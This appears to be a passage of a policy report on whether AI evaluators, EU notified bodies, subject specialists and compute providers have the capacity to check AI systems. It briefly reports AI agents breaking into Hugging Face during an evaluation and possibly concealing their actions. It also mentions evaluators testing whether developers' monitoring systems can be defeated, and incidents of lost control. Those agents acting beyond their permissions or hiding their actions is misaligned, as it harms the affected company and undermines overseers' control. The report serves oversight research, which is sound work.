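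Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important threshold, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. Some evaluators therefore want to test models while developers are still training them. That would ease the workload in the last weeks before launch, but evaluators would have to follow each model for much longer.

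### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the most detailed public record of what a small team of evaluators can do when a developer gives it access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the team's working conditions as well as its findings. Two of the three investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

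OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July and planned for two days on its premises. It then invited the researchers back twice to look at more data and run more experiments, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. For the third, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, which brought the total to around 1,300. The researchers also had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Each return visit substantially deepened their understanding, and they significantly expanded and revised the report. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public would have had a less thorough account and could not easily have known that it was incomplete.

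The agreement was narrow in scope. Its seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. Six of these resemble questions METR had published on 28 July, the day before the agreement, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR was then calling for outsiders to investigate root causes, according to the headline of The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But the agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose during training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would work.

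The researchers could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. So the team could not rerun the model under slightly different conditions to find out what had triggered the behaviour. The team also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, but it could ask for more data and received it several times. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report. The team says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes.

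Besides limits on permission, the team faced a large volume of material. Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to several million tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). If the average was only one million, the 1,300 transcripts held roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than thirty working years to read. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The team thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of those errors. But an investigation of this kind would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help.

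The analysis used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI for its models. That is roughly $22,000 per researcher for each day worked there, or about ten times METR's highest advertised salary per working day. Earlier in the year, someone stole a METR access key for public AI models and ran up a $600,000 bill, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR did not notice the theft for three weeks because its own experiments routinely consume large volumes of tokens.

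OpenAI's own inquiry was far larger. Its models had scanned more than 7 billion logs by early August, and Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that's costing OpenAI* (2026) estimated that the computing cost between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips. The gap is wider than the dollar figures suggest, because the outsiders' $400,000 was at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while Fortune's estimate reflects what the chips cost OpenAI. At customer prices, a similar analysis would have cost far more.

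In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow. Another refused to call the work independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could later refuse access or stop providing free credits. A third noted in OpenAI's defence that it had let the researchers return when the first data proved insufficient. All three points seem fair. The researchers took no payment and were frank about what they could not establish, but OpenAI still decided how much they would see of its own systems.

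No law required OpenAI to let them in. California's SB 53 obliges frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues explain that its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The incident began during an evaluation, so it did not trigger the duty. Platformer also points out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did.

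Ten more investigators could have checked far more of the AI-written analysis against the transcripts, but they would still have had seven questions and no way to query the main model. If the original three had been allowed to query the model and search the logs, they would have had even more material to get through in the same six days.

METR has since advertised for incident investigators. According to the advertisement, as quoted in flyingpenguin's critical blog post *METR DFIR Role*, they would work inside a frontier developer for up to several weeks at a time, probably with one to four METR colleagues. The post objects that the company under examination grants this access and can withdraw it. Staffing would also be a problem. A team of five is a seventh of METR's August headcount, so two serious incidents in the same month could occupy more than a quarter of the organisation.

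### Is access the real limit?

Evaluators and developers have disagreed for years about whether evaluators' limited capacity or developers' reluctance to share access is the bigger obstacle. In a 2024 online exchange, an Anthropic employee wrote that no outside organisation seemed able to carry out a strong audit, so critics were faulting the company for not taking an option that did not exist. A METR staff member replied that METR was somewhat short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations to every leading developer at short notice. But the staff member said that developers' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for lighter work such as commenting on a draft safety policy or having a METR employee observe a company's procedures.

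By 2026, Barnes said that METR's main constraint was now people, and its access had widened considerably. Four companies had opened their most capable internal models to METR, and its staff had spent three weeks at a time trying to defeat the monitoring systems at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. The wider access probably added to the staffing problem, because staff have to read each confidential document and spend weeks learning each internal system. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's last batch of data more than quadrupled the number of transcripts, and the same three people had to make sense of them.

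Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, still named access as the main problem when he spoke to Axios in July. He said developers let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. To him, short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all feel "downstream of this problem". The argument is strong for the windows and connections, which a developer can simply decide to change, but weaker for benchmarks. A developer could pay for a better benchmark, but someone with the right skills would still have to build it, and the price of an unpublished software flaw depends on rival buyers.

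Everyone giving evidence here has an interest in the answer. An evaluator that says it lacks people may attract recruits and donations, and a developer that says nobody is qualified has an excuse for thin outside checks. Chan had already left METR, which may have made it easier for him to criticise the terms developers offer. The public record fits an explanation in which both access and resources limit evaluators. In tests just before release, evaluators often reach the developer's deadline or usage caps before they run out of working hours. In reviews of internal material and investigations of incidents, access determines which questions an evaluator may ask, while staff and computing determine how well it can answer them. Money matters less to METR than access, staff or computing, but it may matter more to a smaller evaluator asked to buy unpublished software flaws.

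Better records could make it clearer whether evaluators can keep up. The METR staff member in the 2024 exchange suggested that if METR had a formal arrangement with a developer and missed an evaluation for lack of capacity, it would want to say publicly that the fault was its own and not the developer's. Few outsiders can now tell which side was responsible for a missed evaluation. Evaluators could publish how many requests they received, how many they turned down, and whether they did so because their staff were busy or the access offered was too limited. Confidentiality agreements might prevent them from naming the developers, but annual totals would still help.

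### What the EU code allows when nobody can be found

The EU's code of practice lets a developer rely on its own tests if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a developer has decided not to release any model that completes more than 35% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its own staff measure 30%. If outside evaluators also got 30%, the developer would have fairly good grounds for going ahead. Without outside evaluators, it has to consider that its staff may have missed a better way of prompting the model and the true figure may be above 35%. It could add safeguards, test for longer or delay the release. It could also decide that five percentage points is a large enough margin. Much depends on how closely the AI Office questions that judgement.

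A developer can fairly easily search in good faith and still fail to find an evaluator in time. The code's example of an early search is a public call lasting four weeks, and most testing should take at least another four. A developer that opens its call eight weeks before launch therefore has no time to wait for an evaluator to become free. In the four-team example at 90% utilisation, the average wait was eight weeks, so the call could close without an appointment even though a qualified team would have been available a month or two later. To allow for that wait, the developer would have to start looking about sixteen weeks before launch, possibly before it has a version of the model worth testing.

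A developer's search for an evaluator can also fail because the terms are poor. An evaluator offered three days on a shared connection, with no right to publish, might reasonably decline, and the developer would have no evaluator, just as if all of them were fully booked. The developer would then need to make a better offer, whereas a shortage would mean Europe needs more evaluators. The AI Office could distinguish the two cases by asking for the dates of the call, the access and testing time offered, and each evaluator's reasons for refusing.

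## Can Europe's certification bodies handle high-risk AI systems?

Notified bodies, which certify some high-risk AI systems before sale in the EU, have a stronger right to information than METR and other frontier evaluators, which see only what developers agree to show them. The AI Act entitles notified bodies to the technical file, to the training and test data where they need it and, as a last resort, to the model's parameters. But a body must first be designated for AI work, and member states have been slow to set up the procedure.

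### Who assesses what under Article 43

Under Article 43 of the Act, the assessment route depends on why a system counts as high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes each route in detail. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body.

Most stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, go through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act and signs a declaration. These systems create no work for notified bodies, however many reach the market. A biometric system needs a notified body unless its provider has fully applied the official standards and chooses internal control. (If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.)

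By contrast, AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the law on that product also requires an outside assessment. Nearly every high-risk system on this route therefore already needs an outside assessor, which is why so much of the assessors' work comes from products such as medical devices.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards. A product that meets them is legally presumed to comply. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can skip the assessment only if it also applies standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

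| Type of system | Who assesses it if the provider fully applies official standards | Who assesses it if standards are missing or only partly applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and most other stand-alone systems | Provider | Provider |
| Biometric systems | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | Notified body |
| AI in products whose law allows self-assessment under standards, such as some toys and boats | Manufacturer | Notified body |
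| AI in products that always need an outside assessment, such as most higher-risk medical devices | Notified body | Notified body |

Jacobs and colleagues object that this approach adopts the product law's view of risk and ignores any danger the AI adds. For instance, most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even when they belong to a higher-risk class. AI used as a safety component in such a device is therefore not classed as high-risk and does not have to meet the requirements for that category.

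### A diagnostic device, step by step

Suppose a company makes software that reads brain scans and warns doctors of a possible stroke. EU medical device law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Jacobs and colleagues explain that software belongs in class III if it informs diagnostic decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed stroke can cause either, so this software is in class III and the company needs a notified body. The software is also high-risk under the AI Act.

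The company applies to one notified body, which examines the software against both laws in a single assessment. Device law requires clinical evidence. For the AI Act, an assessor might ask how the company chose its training scans, whether the software is as accurate on another manufacturer's scanner, what it records when it raises an alarm, and how a radiologist can overrule it. If the documents leave doubts, the notified body can demand more tests or run its own. It can ask for the model's parameters only after other reasonable means have failed.

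The notified body also audits the company's quality management system, which is its set of procedures for controlling design, testing and the handling of faults. If the company passes, the notified body issues a certificate, and the company signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The notified body carries out further audits while the product is on sale. If the software keeps learning after sale, changes that the company described in its original application don't count as substantial modifications and need no new assessment. A careful application can therefore spare the notified body later work.

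The AI Act's 2024 text did not require the quality audit for AI in products. Jacobs and colleagues argue that an assessor can learn little from a single inspection of a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. In 2025 the Commission proposed adding the audit but dropping the compulsory checks of the AI's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some systems might then pass without anyone examining the AI itself. The final 2026 text requires both the audit and the documentation checks, which is better for safety but adds work to each assessment. The extra work should be modest for medical devices, because device law already requires quality audits and the company can combine the two.

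### Where designation stalled

To become a notified body for AI, a testing organisation applies to a notifying authority in its own country and names the types of AI system it wants to assess. It normally attaches an accreditation certificate. If it has none, Article 29, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), requires other documentary evidence of its competence. The authority checks that the organisation is independent of the providers it will assess and permanently employs enough people who understand the relevant AI. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if there is no accreditation certificate. The organisation may carry out assessments under the Act only after this period.

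In March 2026, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for three kinds of biometric AI, which it described as a first under the Act. Even with this accreditation, DEKRA would still need a notifying authority to designate it.

The rules on designation have applied since 2 August 2025, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains, but several countries were not ready. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's network regulator, received its main powers under the Act only when the German implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year later. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, the German bill divides the notifying role among several authorities, while the national accreditation body assesses the applicants. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some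 member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate assessors of AI-enabled devices.

The technical standards are late too. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

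Late standards also give notified bodies more work. Until standards cover all the requirements, every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body, and manufacturers of some toys and boats can't use the exemption in their product laws. Each assessment takes longer because the assessor has to work out, without an agreed test, what counts as adequate accuracy or human oversight.

### Team-NB's warning

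In October 2025 Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, told the Commission that there might be too few notified bodies to assess high-risk AI systems. It said a shortage would jeopardise enforcement, "massively hinder" the AI Act's application and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

The Act obliges notified bodies to employ specialists, and part of Team-NB's concern was that unnecessarily detailed qualification rules would force them to hire far more people. To assess the stroke software, for example, a notified body needs someone who can judge a machine-learning test and someone who can judge the clinical evidence, and few people can do both. If the rules demanded separate experts for brain scans, image-recognition models and software security, a small body might have to hire three people to assess one product. Team-NB also expected unclear rules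 to produce incomplete applications, which take up assessors' time with extra rounds of questions.

Team-NB asked the Commission to use the existing system for appointing notified bodies, since its members already certify AI products under official supervision, and to consider compensating them for rising costs. Its members would gain from both measures, so they have a reason to emphasise the difficulties. But legislators later cited late national preparation as one reason for postponing the rules, which supports that part of Team-NB's account.

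In May 2026 Team-NB said that designation procedures could begin only after the EU and member states had adopted the necessary implementing rules, which might happen in early 2027. If that forecast is right, few medical-device bodies, and perhaps none, will hold an AI designation at the end of 2026, though some countries may have moved faster. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of every designated body and what it may assess, under the article reproduced in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* (2024). Capacity will depend as much on what the listed bodies may assess as on how many there are.

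### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk duties would have applied. It delayed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

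EU legislators explain the new dates in the recitals, the law's introductory paragraphs. They cite delays in producing standards and guidance, setting up national authorities and arranging conformity assessment. They say that applying the rules on the original dates would have put their effective application at risk and raised costs without good reason. These recitals don't mention a shortage of assessors, so legislators mainly wanted time to finish standards and set up institutions.

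The regulation also adds a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. Eleven cover regulated products, three cover biometric systems, and eight cover types of technology, including image processing, text processing and generative AI. The maker of the stroke software would presumably need a body designated for both medical devices and image processing. If a later version used a language model to draft the radiologist's report, the body might also need the generative AI code. Pairing each of the fourteen product and biometric codes with each of the eight technology codes gives 112 possible pairs. Many will rarely arise, but even with twenty notified bodies, some products could have only one possible assessor, or none. As in the waiting-line example, clients then can't share one queue.

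The European Union simplified designation in return. A body that applies under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law allows it. An existing notified body can reuse its documents, and one designated under several product laws has to apply for AI designation only once. These changes save applicants and authorities time, but applicants must still employ people who can assess AI.

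Bodies already designated under product laws may temporarily assess AI in those products without a separate AI designation, if their existing designation involved a check of their independence and AI competence. They must apply for AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before assessments under the product rules become compulsory. If most of them apply near the deadline, the authorities will have about six months to process the applications. A recital limits the temporary power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself sets only a deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body still waiting for an answer in March 2028 could keep assessing AI. Assessors of stand-alone biometric systems have no equivalent arrangement and will need designation by December 2027.

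### More capacity, or a later start?

The regulation mostly postpones demand, though it may also remove some. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure could endanger someone. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers needn't satisfy some requirements twice. Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct assessment system, but much of that work will return because the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

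The AI Office is now responsible for any outside assessment before sale of some systems that are built on general-purpose models or belong to very large online platforms. The Commission must pass the testing on to notified bodies, so this adds no new group of assessors.

Delaying the duty from 2027 to 2028 helps only if notified bodies use the extra year to hire and train assessors. Suppose AI medical devices generate 300 applications a year, and the AI part of each takes 40 person-days to assess. That makes 12,000 person-days a year, or 60 assessors working 200 days each, whichever year the duty starts. If half of the year's applications arrive in a single quarter, notified bodies would need 120 assessors to keep up during those three months.

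Team-NB expects that kind of crowding near the deadline. The transitional rules may reduce it, because a device already lawfully on sale when the product rules start needs no AI assessment until its design changes significantly. (The 2017 medical device rules, by contrast, required many existing products to be reassessed, which contributed to a severe shortage.) The pressure may therefore come later, as companies update software they launched before August 2028.

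### The objections to delay

The same transitional rule is the best argument against postponement. If the company sells a single unit of its stroke software in July 2028, later units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design does not change. The software would still have to pass the ordinary medical device assessment, but no notified body would have to check it against the AI Act. Each month of delay allows more exempt products onto the market.

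Delay can also penalise organisations that prepared early. DEKRA's March announcement urged manufacturers to obtain certification before August 2026, and within five months legislators had moved the deadline to December 2027. A testing company that hired assessors for the original date would have to pay them for another sixteen months before customers were obliged to seek certification. Its competitors may decide it is safer to wait and see whether the next deadline holds.

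Team-NB criticises the delay for medical devices as too short. It says that almost two years had already passed largely unused, and that less than two years would remain to both designate the bodies and assess the products.

Applying the rules in August 2026 would have been worse for biometric systems. Providers could not have relied on standards that didn't exist, so each would have needed a notified body. If none had been designated in time, providers could not lawfully have put new systems on the market, however safe those systems were. That justifies some delay, but the amendment sets no target for the number of notified bodies or assessors that should exist by the new dates. Another EU product law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer because it sets a date, though the duty is weak. Member states must strive to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026 to avoid bottlenecks, according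 to the text in Prighter's *Notification of conformity assessment bodies*.

Medical devices may yet receive further exemptions. The EU is revising its medical device rules, and the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in September that the revision could take devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). After the European Parliament's health committee had considered the reform, the association warned again that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the uncertainty affects capacity regardless, because a notified body deciding in early 2027 whether to hire AI assessors can't be sure how much compulsory work they will have in August 2028.

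## Where do subject specialists run short?

Hiring AI assessors would solve only part of a notified body's staffing problem. When diagnostic software misses a stroke, a clinician still has to judge whether the stroke was visible on the scan and what the delay would have meant for the patient. Evaluators of frontier models need similar help from virologists, chemists and security specialists. Many of these experts have a main job elsewhere and join an audit for a few days, so a count of auditors leaves them out.

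### What the specialists do

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that questions for testing AI models get harder to write as the models improve and master the easier ones. A useful medical question might give a patient's conflicting test results and ask for an unusual diagnosis. Its author must know the medicine, know where AI models tend to go wrong, and be able to defend the right answer to other doctors. Esposito and Zhang think that hiring more people without those skills mostly produces more easy questions.

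Specialists also grade answers. Google, for example, had domain experts judge how accurately two of its Gemini products answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites that test and cautions that graders have biases and gaps in their knowledge, and that biosecurity specialists disagree substantially about how much risk AI adds. A dependable grade therefore requires at least two specialists per answer, which doubles the work.

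In medicine, policing and social work, the harm from an AI system depends on how people use it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits that examine how an AI system fits together with its components, users and surroundings. One of them, on radiology, calls for a radiologist and a data scientist to spend hours together reading every case the AI got wrong. Auditors examining police facial recognition consulted outside experts about which uses were appropriate. Hiring accounts for 12% of the documents, compared with 34.5% for health care. An audit of recruitment software might need an occupational psychologist to judge whether the trait the software scores is relevant to the job. The software's provider does its own assessment, so it can decide whether to consult one.

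Domain experts appear in 44.8% of the documents, about as often as developers. But Davis and colleagues found that the documents were generally unclear about how people should carry out their roles. Nearly two-thirds describe joint audits, often without making clear who leads them or who is responsible for the result. This makes the workload hard to estimate, since "consult a clinician" could mean an hour's call or a month of reading scans. Most of the documents propose a new method instead of applying an existing one, so the 44.8% reflects how often people who design audits expect to need a domain expert and isn't evidence that any audit had to go without one.

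### One biological evaluation, from design to verdict

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large evaluation in enough detail to count much of the labour. Amazon and a contractor, Nemesys Insights, tested whether an unreleased model would help people with little training plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, beyond what they could find online. Some novices wrote plans with the model and others with only a search engine. A third group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

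| Step | People | Work for the biological part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set criteria and scenarios | Four specialists from Nemesys Insights, with Amazon's researchers | Not reported |
| Recruit novices | Over 7,000 people invited and over 2,000 registered, for all four fields | Staff checked every registrant by hand |
| Write and revise plans | 139 novices, with a facilitator for every 5 to 15 | About 1,000 hours, in sessions of six and four hours |
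| Rate the plans | 12 biology specialists, and 32 specialists in terrorism and crime shared with the other fields | 184 plans with two raters of each kind, or 736 ratings |
| Settle disagreements | A third rater of either kind | Up to 368 more ratings |

The result for biology was no material uplift. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans.

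Across all four fields, 67 specialists rated about 700 plans. Gupta and colleagues do not report how long a rating took. If it took an hour, each of the twelve biologists spent 31 to 46 hours on ratings, which is manageable alongside another job. But if six companies each released four models a year and every release needed such a study, the same twelve biologists would each spend at least 740 hours a year on ratings, nearly half their working time.

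A bad result creates more work. In the radiological part, the model crossed the threshold for material uplift. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, then tested the model again under the same framework.

Other developers use far fewer specialists. In a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), two outside influenza specialists helped Nemesys Insights write the scoring rubric, and one specialist used it to grade the novices' plans. With a single grader, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a poor plan or a strict grader. In Amazon's study, a third specialist could step in when two scores differed by at least three points on an eleven-point scale.

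### What a laboratory trial costs

Nobody carries out the plans in these studies, a weakness that extra raters can't fix. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead put 153 novices in a real laboratory. The novices worked with a harmless virus and attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.

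The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and participants attended 37 on average. Together they spent about 22,600 hours, or more than eleven years of full-time work for one person. The study had twelve authors, three independent adjudicators and a ten-person advisory board that included specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and two couriers collected samples so that the staff assessing them would not know who had used AI.

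Even so, the main result was inconclusive. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A standard sample-size calculation suggests that a 90% chance would have required about 870 participants. At the same number of people per session, the laboratory would have needed about 46 weeks. The trial took eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model in that time.

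On the trial's other measures, people with AI generally got further through the steps. A pooled analysis estimated their success on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Amazon's verdicts depend on similar expert estimates of whether a plan would work, so they could also be wrong by a wide margin.

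Few organisations can run a trial like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes comprehensive studies of AI's effect on weapons development as rare, expensive, and constrained by law and ethics. Gupta and colleagues report that an earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten participants, too few to give statistically significant results. Two foundations and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, funded Hong and colleagues. Their main result needed several times as many novices and much more laboratory time, and more virologists would not have made up for that shortfall.

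### Must an audit team mirror the developer?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart. He also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because getting a million documents helps them no more than getting none.

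Taken literally, this would be very hard on small auditors. Suppose a developer employs twelve kinds of specialist, and an audit firm hires one of each, each of whom spends ten days on an audit. If they work 200 days a year, the firm would need twenty audits a year to keep all twelve busy. With five audits, each would be idle three-quarters of the time. A small firm would have to hire specialists by the day, share them with other auditors, or restrict its audits to what its own staff understand. Restricting the audit is reasonable as long as the firm says in its published conclusion what it left out.

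Chiodo's rule seems too strict in some cases. One experienced engineer can probably check several related roles, and a team of three learned a good deal about the Hugging Face break-in. The rule is also too lenient when the developer's own staff has gaps. If a developer employs no virologist, an audit team that mirrors its staff will have none either, and may not notice what the developer overlooked. Auditors would do better to choose specialists based on the harms they have to assess, then check that selection against the developer's list of roles.

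### Why supply grows slowly

Virologists take years to train, and most have never looked for weak points in an AI model. Secrecy adds to the difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some evaluators withhold sensitive results entirely, so the next team can't easily reuse the method. Test questions also have to stay private, or they may end up in a model's training data, so an academic who spends a month writing them may have nothing to publish. A specialist who needs a security clearance may get it too late to test a model before launch.

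AI companies compete for the same specialists. Esposito and Zhang analysed pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who worked through micro1, which supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, the professionals earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Some of that premium would probably appear without any shortage, because people who would earn less have little reason to sign up. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was also about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, which is better evidence of a shortage. The data do not cover virology or weapons expertise, so they are weak evidence about the specialists that biological evaluations need.

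Paid work for a developer can also disqualify a specialist from public work. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) excludes anyone employed by or under contract with an AI provider. A chemist whom a developer contracts to grade answers therefore can't advise the regulator on the same risks.

Several organisations also rely on the same few people. Nemesys Insights worked on both the Amazon and the Beam trials. One of the three adjudicators in the laboratory trial was also on the SecureBio team, which evaluates models for Anthropic. Hong and colleagues thank staff at six AI companies for help designing and running the trial. This overlap makes it easier to share methods, but a busy month for these people could delay several evaluations at once.

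### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office has as many members as the law allows but may have little working time. The Commission appointed 60 experts for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the Commission to consider the expected workload when it sets the number of experts for each term.

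Besides sending alerts and evaluating models, panel members can advise on which models pose systemic risk, help develop evaluation methods, and assist national authorities on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). For each task the AI Office requests, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur (lead author) and two contributors. It pays only those three people, and they may not delegate the work.

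Other members also have unpaid work, because they have to read the evidence to vote responsibly. A formal alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, which is 31 people if every seat is filled. A rapporteur who wants the Commission to demand information from a developer needs the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 people on a full panel.

Neither the regulation nor the call for applicants specifies how many days members must work. Members must attend meetings, prepare for them, comment on documents and give each task "the necessary effort". *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, an online forum post for potential applicants, describes the role as not full-time, with periodic tasks that have deadlines. If each member gave 20 days a year, the panel would supply 1,200 days, equivalent to six full-time people to serve the AI Office and the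 authorities of 27 countries.

Subject knowledge may be even scarcer. The call lists eight areas of expertise, and one of them covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as manipulation, discrimination and public health. The panel can include at most three nationals of any one country, so the Commission can't always add the best available specialist in a narrow subject.

Many of the panel's members already do related work. The European Commission's list includes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Markus Anderljung and Jassi Pannu, who commented on a draft of the laboratory trial. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel also includes three current and two former members of a single research centre. They may well be the best people for the job, but a serious incident could take some of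 them away from the panel's work. This could happen soon, since the panel held a special meeting in October on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

### How much of the shortage is documented?

The direct evidence of a shortage is weak. Amazon found its twelve biologists, Hong and colleagues filled their advisory board, and the Commission filled all 60 seats on its panel. However, successful recruitment is easier to see than failed recruitment, because an evaluator who can't find a virologist may have no study to publish. Chiodo's view comes from long experience of audits, but it is one practitioner's judgement. Esposito and Zhang write of an "evaluative 1%" of professionals who can produce the hardest questions, but they take the label from their own theoretical work and don't support it with a count.

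The pay gap between hard and easy tasks and the small size of most trials with human participants are both documented, but neither proves that evaluators have run out of specialists. A developer with only one grader may have chosen not to pay for a second, and a larger budget could fix that within weeks. A shortage is most plausible where an evaluation needs someone who knows a particular pathogen, understands AI models, holds a clearance and has no contract with a developer. Few people are likely to meet all four conditions, and higher pay would not quickly produce more of them.

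## What is asked of compute providers, and can they carry it?

Compute providers already meter their customers' use for billing, so they start from a stronger position than evaluators or notified bodies. Governments and researchers have asked them to check customers' identities, record large training runs and report some of those runs to the authorities. Auditors and academics also want them to provide computing power for tests.

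### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed four roles for compute providers. They would protect models from theft, record how much computing large customers use, verify what those customers report about that use, and cut off customers that break the rules. Banks do similar work when they check identities and investigate suspicious transfers, but there are far more banks than companies that can host a frontier training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order was set to require American cloud companies to report some training runs by foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted the records to cover domestic customers too.

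In the earlier example of 25,000 chips rented for 116 days, the provider could tell from the bill alone that the chips carried out at most about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and readings of how busy they were might lower the estimate to 10^26. Power use and traffic between machines help show what kind of work the chips were doing. In training, thousands of chips work on one job and constantly exchange results. A model in public use runs on many small groups of chips, and their load rises and falls during the day.

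| Data | Do providers already collect it? | What it helps establish | Can a customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Type of chip and hours rented | Yes | Size and type of the job | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Size and type of the job | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |
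| Activity of individual chips | Some do | Size and type of the job | Partly, probably at the cost of slower work |

These records don't show what data the customer trained on, which model it is running, or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not establish any of this without looking at the customer's code and data. They hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually help. It runs a program in a sealed part of a chip, which can then prove certain facts about the program without revealing the rest.

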